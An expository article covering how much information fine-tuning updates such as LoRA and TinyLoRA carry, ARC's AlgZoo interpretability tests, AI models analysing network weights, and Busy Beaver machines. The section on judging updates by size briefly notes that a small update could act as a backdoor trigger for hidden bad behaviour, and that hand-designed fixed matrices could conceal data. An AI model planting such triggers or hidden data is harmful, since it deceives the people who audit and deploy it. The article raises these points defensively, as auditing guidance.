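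Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters with the same random sequences that Morris and colleagues had used. They started from a small language model with 2.2 million parameters:

| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
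| LoRA on the MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on the attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 extra input vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

In the last four rows, the original model stayed frozen. An adapter on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored about 50% more than one on the attention layers, with almost the same number of parameters. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the difference was more than fourfold. Tan and colleagues suggest one reason is that a change in an MLP layer acts directly on the position where the model makes its prediction, whereas a change in attention acts through averages over earlier positions.

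Tan and colleagues also attached the rank-16 adapter to a frozen model with random weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scale was too small to give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter. The 0.71 figure therefore does not show that an adapter needs a model with some knowledge to build on.

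That one number increased the adapter's memory by about 495,000 bits, though an ordinary 32-bit number could not hold them itself. The adapter's other 197,000 parameters already had the space, but the decoder had made it unusable. An adapter's parameter count is a poor guide to its capacity unless one also knows what the adapter is attached to.

Fine-tuning can also store far less information than the trained parameters could hold. Tan and colleagues compared two ways of training the same adapter. *Supervised* fine-tuning shows the model the correct answers. *Reinforcement learning* has the model try its own answers and rewards the good ones. For three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, so both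 methods used a tiny share of its capacity.

The difference was greater for secrets hidden in the training data, such as a two-digit code belonging to an invented user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in these codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because it can reward a model for a secret only if the model happens to guess it, which rarely happened.

### Thirteen numbers that change a language model

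Reinforcement learning appears to need very little storage, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) investigates how little. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters, while an adapter made with the paper's method, TinyLoRA, can have as few as one.

It starts by breaking each weight matrix W into simple components, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each component takes one direction in the input, multiplies it by a strength and sends it to one direction in the output. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest components, and the main experiments use r = 2. The new matrix is

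W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the input directions, Σ holds the strengths, and the columns of U are the output directions. All three come from W and stay fixed. Each P is a fixed matrix of random numbers, 2 by 2 here. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u.

In the simplest case there is one v for each weight matrix. If the four entries of P are 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.3, and v is 0.1, the expression in brackets has the entries 0.05, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.03. Doubling v doubles all four. The number v therefore controls how far W moves in a direction fixed beforehand, and that movement can change millions of weights at once.

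Several matrices share the same v to reduce the count further. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 196 in total. If each group of up to 16 matrices shares one number, 13 numbers remain, which is the smallest setting that Morris and colleagues report for this model on their harder tests. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters on GSM8K, a collection of about 7,500 school-level arithmetic word problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to only 83%. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95% with reinforcement learning but only 84% with supervised training, which needed at least a million parameters to work well.

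Their explanation is that supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every word of the example solutions, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and a very small adapter can't store all of that. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and that bit is relevant to the task. Tan and colleagues' measurements partly support this. They also show that reinforcement learning can store answers if the model already produces them often, because rewarding an attempt reinforces the whole answer.

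### Where the ability to solve the problems is

The 13 numbers total 208 bits, so they can specify at most 2^208 versions of the model. They can't record even one bit about each of the 7,500 training problems. Under the content claim, they therefore can't contain a list of answers, and it is hard to see how they could contain a method for solving word problems in English either.

Both must come from the decoder, which here includes the frozen model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 7.6 billion parameters, or about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each, nearly 600 million times as many bits as the update. The 13 numbers select a behaviour that the frozen model can already almost produce. Nearly all the information is in the decoder, unlike in Boué's formula, where the parameter contains the data.

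Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Several of their results point the same way:

- Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of the best performance. If the update contained the skill, there would be no reason for it to shrink as the frozen model grew.
- Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.
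- The starting point depends on the test conditions. The paper also quotes a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, from earlier work. Against that figure, 13 numbers add less than four points. If a different set-up alone can raise the score by 12 points, much of the 15-point gain may come from how the model presents its answers.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder problems, was 74.6% with 13 trained parameters, compared with 64.6% for the untrained model in that earlier work, so the change isn't only cosmetic.

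One result seems to conflict with the evidence from rounding. Morris and colleagues compared updates of equal size in bytes on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The 32-bit updates performed best, even though they contained only half as many numbers as the 16-bit ones. It makes sense that precision would matter more when an update has only a few numbers and each one changes hundreds of millions of weights.

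Another possible explanation is that the extra digits help only during training. Gradient descent makes many tiny adjustments, and a 16-bit number can round them all away. Rounding the trained 32-bit numbers to 16 bits would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test. In either case, 32 bits is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that digit encodings use.

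### Fitting a text into one input vector

An input trained for a frozen model can also contain a lot of specific data. A language model turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, before processing it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Yuri Kuratov and colleagues left the model frozen and added one extra vector at the start of its input. They then used gradient descent to adjust that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text word for word.

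Llama-3.1-8B recovered up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. The vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Llama has about 128,000 different tokens, so writing out 1,568 of them without compression takes about 26,600 bits, which is well within the counting bound.

The vector needs to hold much less than that, because the frozen model can already predict much of the text. Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depended on how well the model could predict the text, not on the text's length. For example, if the model would otherwise need 3 bits per token, the vector has to supply about 4,700 bits, or just over one bit per number. Random words are much harder for the model to predict, so the vector can hold fewer tokens of such text.

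The vector contains much more of the result than the 13 numbers do. The model could not have produced that exact passage without it, and a different text needs a different vector. The vector contains roughly what the model would otherwise get wrong, rather than a copy of the text. Only this model can use that information, so another model given the same 4,096 numbers would produce something unrelated.

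Input vectors don't always store this much. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 190 vectors stored only 0.19 bits per number, or about ten sequences in total. That model was thousands of times smaller, the sequences were random, and the same vectors had to work for all of them. So the capacity of similar parameters can vary widely with the decoder and the task.

### Judging a fine-tuned model by the size of its update

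The size of an update limits how much new information it can add. A 26-byte file can't contain a company's customer records, whatever model it is attached to, but a typical LoRA adapter can. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, and Tan and colleagues estimate that it could hold at least 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Anyone who publishes such an adapter should assume that it may reveal some of its training data, particularly after supervised training.

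This limit holds only if the rest of the decoder, including the random matrices in TinyLoRA, was fixed beforehand. Trying 1,000 sets of matrices and keeping the best would add about 10 bits of information not reflected in the number of trained parameters. Someone who designed the matrices by hand could store almost anything in them. A recipient can guard against this by generating the matrices from a published random seed.

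The size of an update does not limit how much it changes the model's behaviour. One bit can switch between two behaviours if the frozen model can already produce both. A developer who controlled the original model could train it to behave badly only when a particular small update was present, and the update would then look harmless if judged by its size. The GSM8K experiments did not involve hidden behaviour of this kind, but they show that ordinary training can find a 26-byte update with a large effect.

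A small update that works well is therefore mainly evidence that the frozen model was already close to the new behaviour. Finding out what else the update changed requires comparing the original and updated models on a wide range of inputs or examining their internal computation, which involves all 7.6 billion parameters.

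## Trained networks of 10 to 432 parameters that researchers tried to explain

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a set of small neural networks meant as a test for researchers who hope to understand such networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained each on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has only an incomplete explanation of it so far.

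ARC argued that interpretability researchers had put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. If researchers are ever to understand a large language model completely, they should first find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand.

### The task and the network

ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.5, 1.2, 0.9 the right answer is the third position. These networks are *recurrent*, which means that they read one number at a time and carry a memory forward. The memory consists of one value for each neuron. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has three weight matrices:

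- The input weights (d numbers) determine how a newly read number affects each neuron.
- The recurrent weights (d × d numbers) determine how the neurons' old values affect their new ones.
- The output weights (n × d numbers) turn the final values into a score for each position.

At each step the network multiplies the old values by the recurrent weights, adds the new number times the input weights, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. After the last number, the position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with d neurons and n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters, which gives 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

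### What counts as an explanation

ARC wants to explain why such a network is usually right when the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. *Sampling*, or running the network on many random inputs and counting the correct answers, measures its accuracy but doesn't explain it. ARC therefore asks for a *mechanistic estimate*, a prediction of the accuracy deduced from the network's weights.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference. Suppose a rough argument from a network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate for only those 100 inputs and keep predicting 0 for the rest until the network's structure provided a reason to change that prediction.

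This caution could help with very rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with a million runs and multiply the results.

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. It compares the estimate's squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation, and it uses *surprise accounting*. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces the second method with a small logic circuit that has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs TRUE, although its AND, OR and NOT gates look random. Without an explanation, the constant output amounts to 256 bits of surprise, one for each possible input.

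Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the total, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so 256 TRUEs in a row become less surprising, and the total falls to about 107 bits. A much better explanation is that the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half. Checking this takes 22 more comparisons, which add one bit each. Since either a statement or its negation is always true, the OR gate always outputs TRUE, so no surprise is left and the total is 23 bits.

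ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of *bits of optimisation* that went into choosing it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks uses ten bits. Training can't use more bits of optimisation than the weights contain, which is 13,824 bits for the 432-parameter network at 32 bits per weight. The parameter count and precision therefore limit how much there is to explain, but not how long it takes to find the explanation.

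### The network with 10 parameters

In ARC's smallest case, a network receives two numbers, x and then y, and has to identify the position of the smaller one. The easiest version to understand is one that ARC wrote by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Its first neuron ends with the value y − x if y is larger and 0 otherwise, which counts toward choosing the first position. Its second neuron ends with x − y if x is larger and 0 otherwise, which counts toward choosing the second.

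This version always gives the right answer. For x = 3 and y = 1, the neurons have values 3 and 0 after the first step. In the second step, the first neuron gets −3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second gets 3 − 1 = 2. The second neuron has the larger value, so the network selects the second number.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights aren't exactly 1 and −1. ARC analysed the difference between the two scores. Because the network uses ReLU and adds no constants, this difference is linear within each of six wedges that meet at the origin of the (x, y) plane. In each wedge it equals ax − by for some positive a and b, and the network picks y when the difference is positive.

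In four of the wedges, only one neuron is on at the end, and it gives the correct answer. Both neurons are on in the other two wedges, which contain the line x = y, where the correct answer changes. The network would be perfect in these two wedges only if a and b were equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048.

The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted very slightly from x = y, and the network is wrong only in the two slivers between the lines. Together the slivers cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, and random inputs from a bell curve are equally likely to fall in any direction, so the error rate should be about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to what ARC measured. The deduction takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas sampling to the same accuracy would take tens of thousands of runs.

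ARC's tally of the surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each recurrent weight is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a and b is larger in the four wedges with one neuron on | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2,048 in the other two wedges | 22 |

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, which probably had to make a and b nearly equal to reach such high accuracy. ARC didn't measure the optimisation directly. The firm upper limit is 320 bits, the total size of the ten 32-bit weights.

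### The network with 32 parameters

ARC explained the smallest network by checking every linear piece, a method that quickly becomes impractical as sequences lengthen and neurons are added. In the 10-parameter network, the first input number creates two cases, depending on its sign, and the second splits each case into three. If every further number also tripled the count, a sequence of ten numbers would produce 39,366 pieces. Even at one bit per piece, checking them would involve far more surprise than the 13,824 bits in the weights of the 432-parameter network. With 16 neurons the count could grow much faster, because each neuron can add a boundary, so the second number could split each case into 17.

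By ARC's standard, a list of all the pieces would no longer be an explanation. It would be longer and less useful than the weights themselves, and it would take more computation than sampling.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work of explaining the 32-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The handwritten 10-parameter network has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping the two neurons, so checking the cases where x is positive also covers those where x is negative. In a trained network such symmetries are only approximate, and treating them as exact introduces errors.

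ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smallest network. ARC also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### The network with 432 parameters

The largest of the three networks finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC couldn't check its linear pieces even with symmetries, so it looked for neurons whose values have a recognisable meaning.

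It started with neurons 2 and 4, which have no strong connections from the other neurons. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' old values. Neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. Here are their values for the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.9:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
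| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier.

Neurons 6 and 7 use these values. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number, which is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 in the example. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-latest number. Without 1.2, the maximum is 0.9, so neuron 6 holds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. ARC calls such a quantity a *leave-one-out maximum*. The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest number. Neuron 1 combines the four other neurons to leave out the third-latest number.

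ARC extended this idea into a handwritten network with 22 neurons and 726 parameters, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, and ARC understands it because ARC chose the weights.

The trained network is still only partly explained. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handwritten network. The descriptions of neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are also approximate, because they treat weights close to 1 as exactly 1 and leave out weak connections. These errors grow as one neuron's description builds on another's. As a result, ARC could not use what it had learned to make a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

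Sampling is hard to beat here because the network is so small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so ten thousand runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. That many runs typically estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has issued an open challenge to match this with a mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation, and would regard success as a major research breakthrough. Because a single correct estimate could be luck, ARC proposes adding random noise to the weights many times and testing the method on all the resulting networks.

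### Attempts since January 2026

Several readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network after ARC published it. One closely predicted the values of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. That reader had not yet looked at large parts of the network.

Another reader, Keane, found that setting all the inputs to zero except the two largest made the network 100% accurate, so the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. Keane also worked out which ReLUs are on at each step. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. However, the matrix depends on the positions of the two largest numbers, which can form 90 ordered pairs. Keane observed many of these patterns by running the network. ARC's standard would require deriving them from the weights and then using them to predict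 the accuracy.

ARC itself turned to networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that predicts their average outputs more efficiently than sampling can. The method starts with statistics of the random inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

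Each of those networks has about 328,000 weights, roughly 760 times as many as the one ARC couldn't explain. Random weights are easier to handle because their effects tend to average out, so a few statistics describe each layer well. Training creates dependencies between neurons that these statistics miss. The 2026 contest that AIcrowd organised with ARC in this kind of estimation was also limited to random networks, and AIcrowd described the problem as "remarkably hard" for trained ones.

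AlgZoo's networks are also recurrent, which adds to the difficulty. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to predict than random networks without recurrence, because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, and some very short programs, such as the Busy Beaver machines, are very hard to predict.

ARC's eventual method may not help people understand a network, because ARC expects a full explanation to be about as long as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. This would satisfy ARC's aim of predicting dangerous behaviour, but it would not support the claim that small models are easy for people to understand.

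### AI models that read weights

AI models can now do some of this work. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 83% of 1,461 test problems that involved analysing, repairing or building small networks. In one problem, Astra had to find how many steps a recurrent network of about 20 neurons, containing six counters, would take before its outputs repeated. The answer could exceed 10^13. Astra read the cycle lengths of the counters from the weights and combined them using a classical theorem about remainders, without running the network.

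Astra solved all 478 problems in which a program had written the weights, even when the program had shuffled and rescaled the neurons to disguise the design. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. Most of those 241 problems also depended on how a network would respond to real data that Astra couldn't see. On problems with trained weights that didn't depend on unseen data, Astra failed only 6% of the time.

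The accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network depends only on its weights and a known distribution of inputs, so the problem of explaining it resembles those that Astra usually solved. A current model might well get further than ARC's researchers had by January. AI models are improving quickly at such tasks. Astra solved 13 of a set of 30 problems drawn from those it found hardest, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29. But most of these problems require only one answer or one working change to a network, which can take much less than a full explanation.

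An AI model can also predict what a network will do without understanding why. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) gave a language model the weights of networks with 67 to 4,099 parameters and asked it for the networks' outputs. It made no mistakes, but it wrote about 5.6 times as much for every tenfold increase in parameters, which suggests that it was working through the calculation. They couldn't confirm which model was answering through the interface they used.

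They then tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on specially constructed networks. They swapped some output connections while preserving each layer's overall statistics, and the model gave the new output for 91% of the inputs whose output had changed. When they switched off its step-by-step reasoning, they found no evidence that it used the weights at all. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly concludes that the model it tested relied on "local arithmetic plus priors" instead of tracing how information flows through the network.

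Being able to step through a small network meets Lipton's criterion of simulatability, and having fewer parameters clearly makes this easier. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra, working without tools, could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. ARC's researchers could also easily simulate the 432-parameter network, but doing so didn't give them an explanation of its accuracy.

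### Which questions are hard in general

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to answer a question grows with the size of the problem. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues applied this approach to explanations. They compared three types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; single neurons, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold; and ReLU networks with several layers.

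| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Are there k inputs that settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? | Easy | Very hard | Very hard |

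"Easy" means the work grows no faster than some power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows such a method, and most theorists believe none exists.

For a single neuron, the smallest input change that flips the output is easy to find by changing the most influential inputs first. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 1, all three inputs are on, and the neuron outputs yes when the total is at least 6. Switching off the input with weight 5 lowers the total from 9 to 4 and changes the output to no.

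ReLU networks are at least as hard as the two simpler types on every question, which supports part of the usual view. But neither simpler type is easier than the other overall, so which of those two is more interpretable depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. They did not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable.

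The last question in the table is the closest to ARC's, because a network's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. Even for a single neuron, nobody knows an efficient way to count exactly. An approximate count is much easier to get, which is one reason for ARC to ask for estimates.

Counting input combinations for a single neuron is hard when its weights are very precise. If a neuron has 40 yes-or-no inputs and its weights are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the total can never exceed 4,000. A program can go through the inputs in turn and record how many combinations produce each total, which takes about 160,000 table entries instead of a trillion separate checks. With very long weights, almost every combination could have its own total, so this method would no longer save much work. Barceló and colleagues therefore measure a network's size by the number of bits in its weights rather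 than the number of weights.

Later work extended the analysis to other kinds of explanation. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the search for the circuit behind a particular behaviour. They proved that many versions of this search are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough, but that some more modest searches are feasible. In 2025 Shahaf Bassan and colleagues studied models that combine the votes of several simpler ones. They found that explaining a small group of decision trees is feasible, but explaining even a fixed number of linear models together can be intractable, although each is easy to explain separately.

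All of these results describe how the work grows in the worst case. They don't show that any particular 432-parameter network is hard to explain, and a trained network may have regularities that make it easier to explain than the worst case.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity instead. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the same function and so have the same complexity. The theorem doesn't show that the difference has to be large or that it matters in practice.

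Rao also uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how hard a function is for people to understand. AlgZoo is evidence against using it this way. The 432-parameter network has a short description, so under Rao's definition the network would count as its own perfect explanation for anyone able to handle a function of about that complexity. But that description did not enable ARC to explain the network's accuracy.

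### The case for small models

The effort claim still has some support, because among networks of the same design trained on the same kind of task, smaller ones were easier to explain. ARC explained the 10-parameter network almost completely and the 32-parameter network fairly well, but got stuck on the 432-parameter one. Size also limits which methods are practical. Checking every linear piece worked for two neurons but was infeasible for 16.

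Within the 432-parameter network, ARC's progress depended on how the neurons were connected. The five neurons it could describe were those with few strong connections. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they trained language models with most of the weights set to zero. They could explain some of the circuits, even though their models had far more parameters than any in AlgZoo.

In their circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark, for example, one neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

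This mechanism is easy to follow, even though the surrounding model is large. But Gao and colleagues checked only that the circuit could do the task on its own. ARC's stricter standard requires predicting from the weights how often the circuit will fail. The explanation also covers only one narrow behaviour, whereas ARC was trying to explain everything its 432-parameter model does.

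## Very short programs whose behaviour is hard to establish

ARC could not fully explain its 432-parameter network, whose weights take up 13,824 bits. Far shorter programs, with no real numbers in them, can also be hard to predict. The Turing machine Antihydra takes 56 bits to write down, so it would fit in a single 64-bit parameter, but nobody knows whether it ever stops.

### Turing machines and the Busy Beaver problem

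Turing (1936) described a very simple kind of computer in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. It has an endless tape divided into squares, with a symbol on each. At every step the machine is at one square and in one of a fixed number of states. A table of rules determines what it does next. Here is the table for a machine with two states, A and B:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
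|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Halt |

If this machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it halts at the sixth step and leaves four 1s behind.

A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n entries in its table. Each entry either halts the machine or combines one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of n states, so it has 4n + 1 options. There are therefore (4n + 1)^(2n) possible machines. This is 21^10, or 16.7 trillion, for five states, and 25^12, or about 6 × 10^16, for six. So 44 bits can specify any five-state machine and 56 bits any six-state one. The decoder, a short program that follows the table, is the same for every machine.

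In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long an n-state machine can run on a tape of 0s before it halts. The longest possible time is called S(n), and finding it is the *Busy Beaver problem*. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

Anyone who knew S(n) could find out whether a given n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt. Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide this for every machine, so no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. Mathematicians can still prove individual values of S(n).

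### The five-state machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the record. In 2022 an online collaboration called bbchallenge took up the problem, and in 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof that it was, written in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

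The proof avoids examining all 16.7 trillion machines separately by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine reaches it. For example, if the first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in A", the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries. One check therefore covers all 21^9, or about 794 billion, machines that begin with this entry. This method left 181,385,789 machines to examine.

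Halting machines were easy to deal with because a computer can quickly run 47 million steps, but showing that a machine never halts requires a mathematical argument. Most automatic methods in the proof look for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting tape, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts.

These methods failed on 13 machines, and members of the collaboration had to write a separate proof for each. One machine, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take about 10^35 years at a billion steps per second. Skelet #10 runs two counters that use Fibonacci numbers as place values. Skelet #17 counts in a disguised version of Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. The Coq proof that settles whether this 44-bit program halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

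The record-holder itself is easier to follow. Pascal Michel showed in 1993, as the bibliography *The 3x+1 problem* records, that it repeatedly applies a simple rule to a number. The rule turns 3m into 5m + 6 and 3m + 1 into 5m + 9, and the machine halts when it reaches a number of the form 3m + 2. Starting from 0, which corresponds to the blank tape, the numbers are

0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366, 12284.

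The last one is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine halts. Fourteen lines of arithmetic replace 47 million steps, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to find out that there are 14 lines.

### Antihydra

In June 2024 mxdys noticed a six-state machine that seemed to behave randomly, and another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out its rule. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, the machine in effect keeps a number h, which starts at 8, and a counter c, which starts at 0. It repeats these steps:

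- If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
- Halt if c is −1.
- Otherwise add half of h to h, rounding the half down.

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and those of c begin 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the values of h so far include more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

That looks extremely unlikely. If odd and even numbers occurred at random with equal probability, c would rise by an average of 0.5 per round. Enthusiasts have simulated 2^38 rounds (about 275 billion), and c has passed 2^37.

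The chance that c will ever fall back to −1 is easy to work out for a random sequence. Let r be the probability that c ever drops one below its current value. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise c rises by two and then has to drop by one three times, so

r = 1/2 + r³/2.

The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To get from 2^37 to −1, c would need more than 137 billion decreases of 1, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^(28 billion).

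This is not a proof, because nothing about the sequence is random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine is certain to halt when mathematicians have proved that it never does. Long simulations are not conclusive either. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that one six-state machine halts only after so many steps that nobody could physically write the number in standard notation.

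Antihydra resembles the *Collatz problem*, since both involve a sequence with different rules for odd and even numbers. The Collatz rule halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1, and the question is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done with AI, describes a computer-checked proof from September 2026 that at least a fixed proportion of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps, but lists the full problem as open. Antihydra's problem involves only one starting number, but nobody has found a shortcut for that either.

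After n rounds, h is one more than the whole part of K × (3/2)^n, where K is a constant of about 7.864. The digits of K therefore determine whether h is odd or even after each round, much as the digits of the parameter in Boué's one-parameter formula determine his data. But Boué could calculate his parameter from data he already had, while the only way to get K's digits from its definition is to run the sequence.

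BusyBeaverWiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved in late October 2026. AI has helped with many of the other six-state machines. The number still undecided fell from 1,416 in November 2025 (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2025) to 608 by 30 October 2026 (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). Those left include several more machines like Antihydra, which researchers call *Cryptids*. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) defines a Cryptid as a machine that has an exact, compact mathematical description but whose halting is unresolved.

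Antihydra and ARC's 432-parameter network are hard to analyse in different ways. ARC can easily measure how often its network is right but can't explain why. Racheline's rule explains everything Antihydra does from one round to the next, but nobody has been able to prove whether the program halts.

### A machine that set theory cannot decide

Nobody designed Antihydra, but people can design machines whose halting depends on almost any mathematical question. For example, a 25-state machine checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. By the same count as before, this machine takes 333 bits, or 42 bytes.

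BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The machine can be described in about 2,140 bits, or 270 bytes. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, which implies that the machine never halts.

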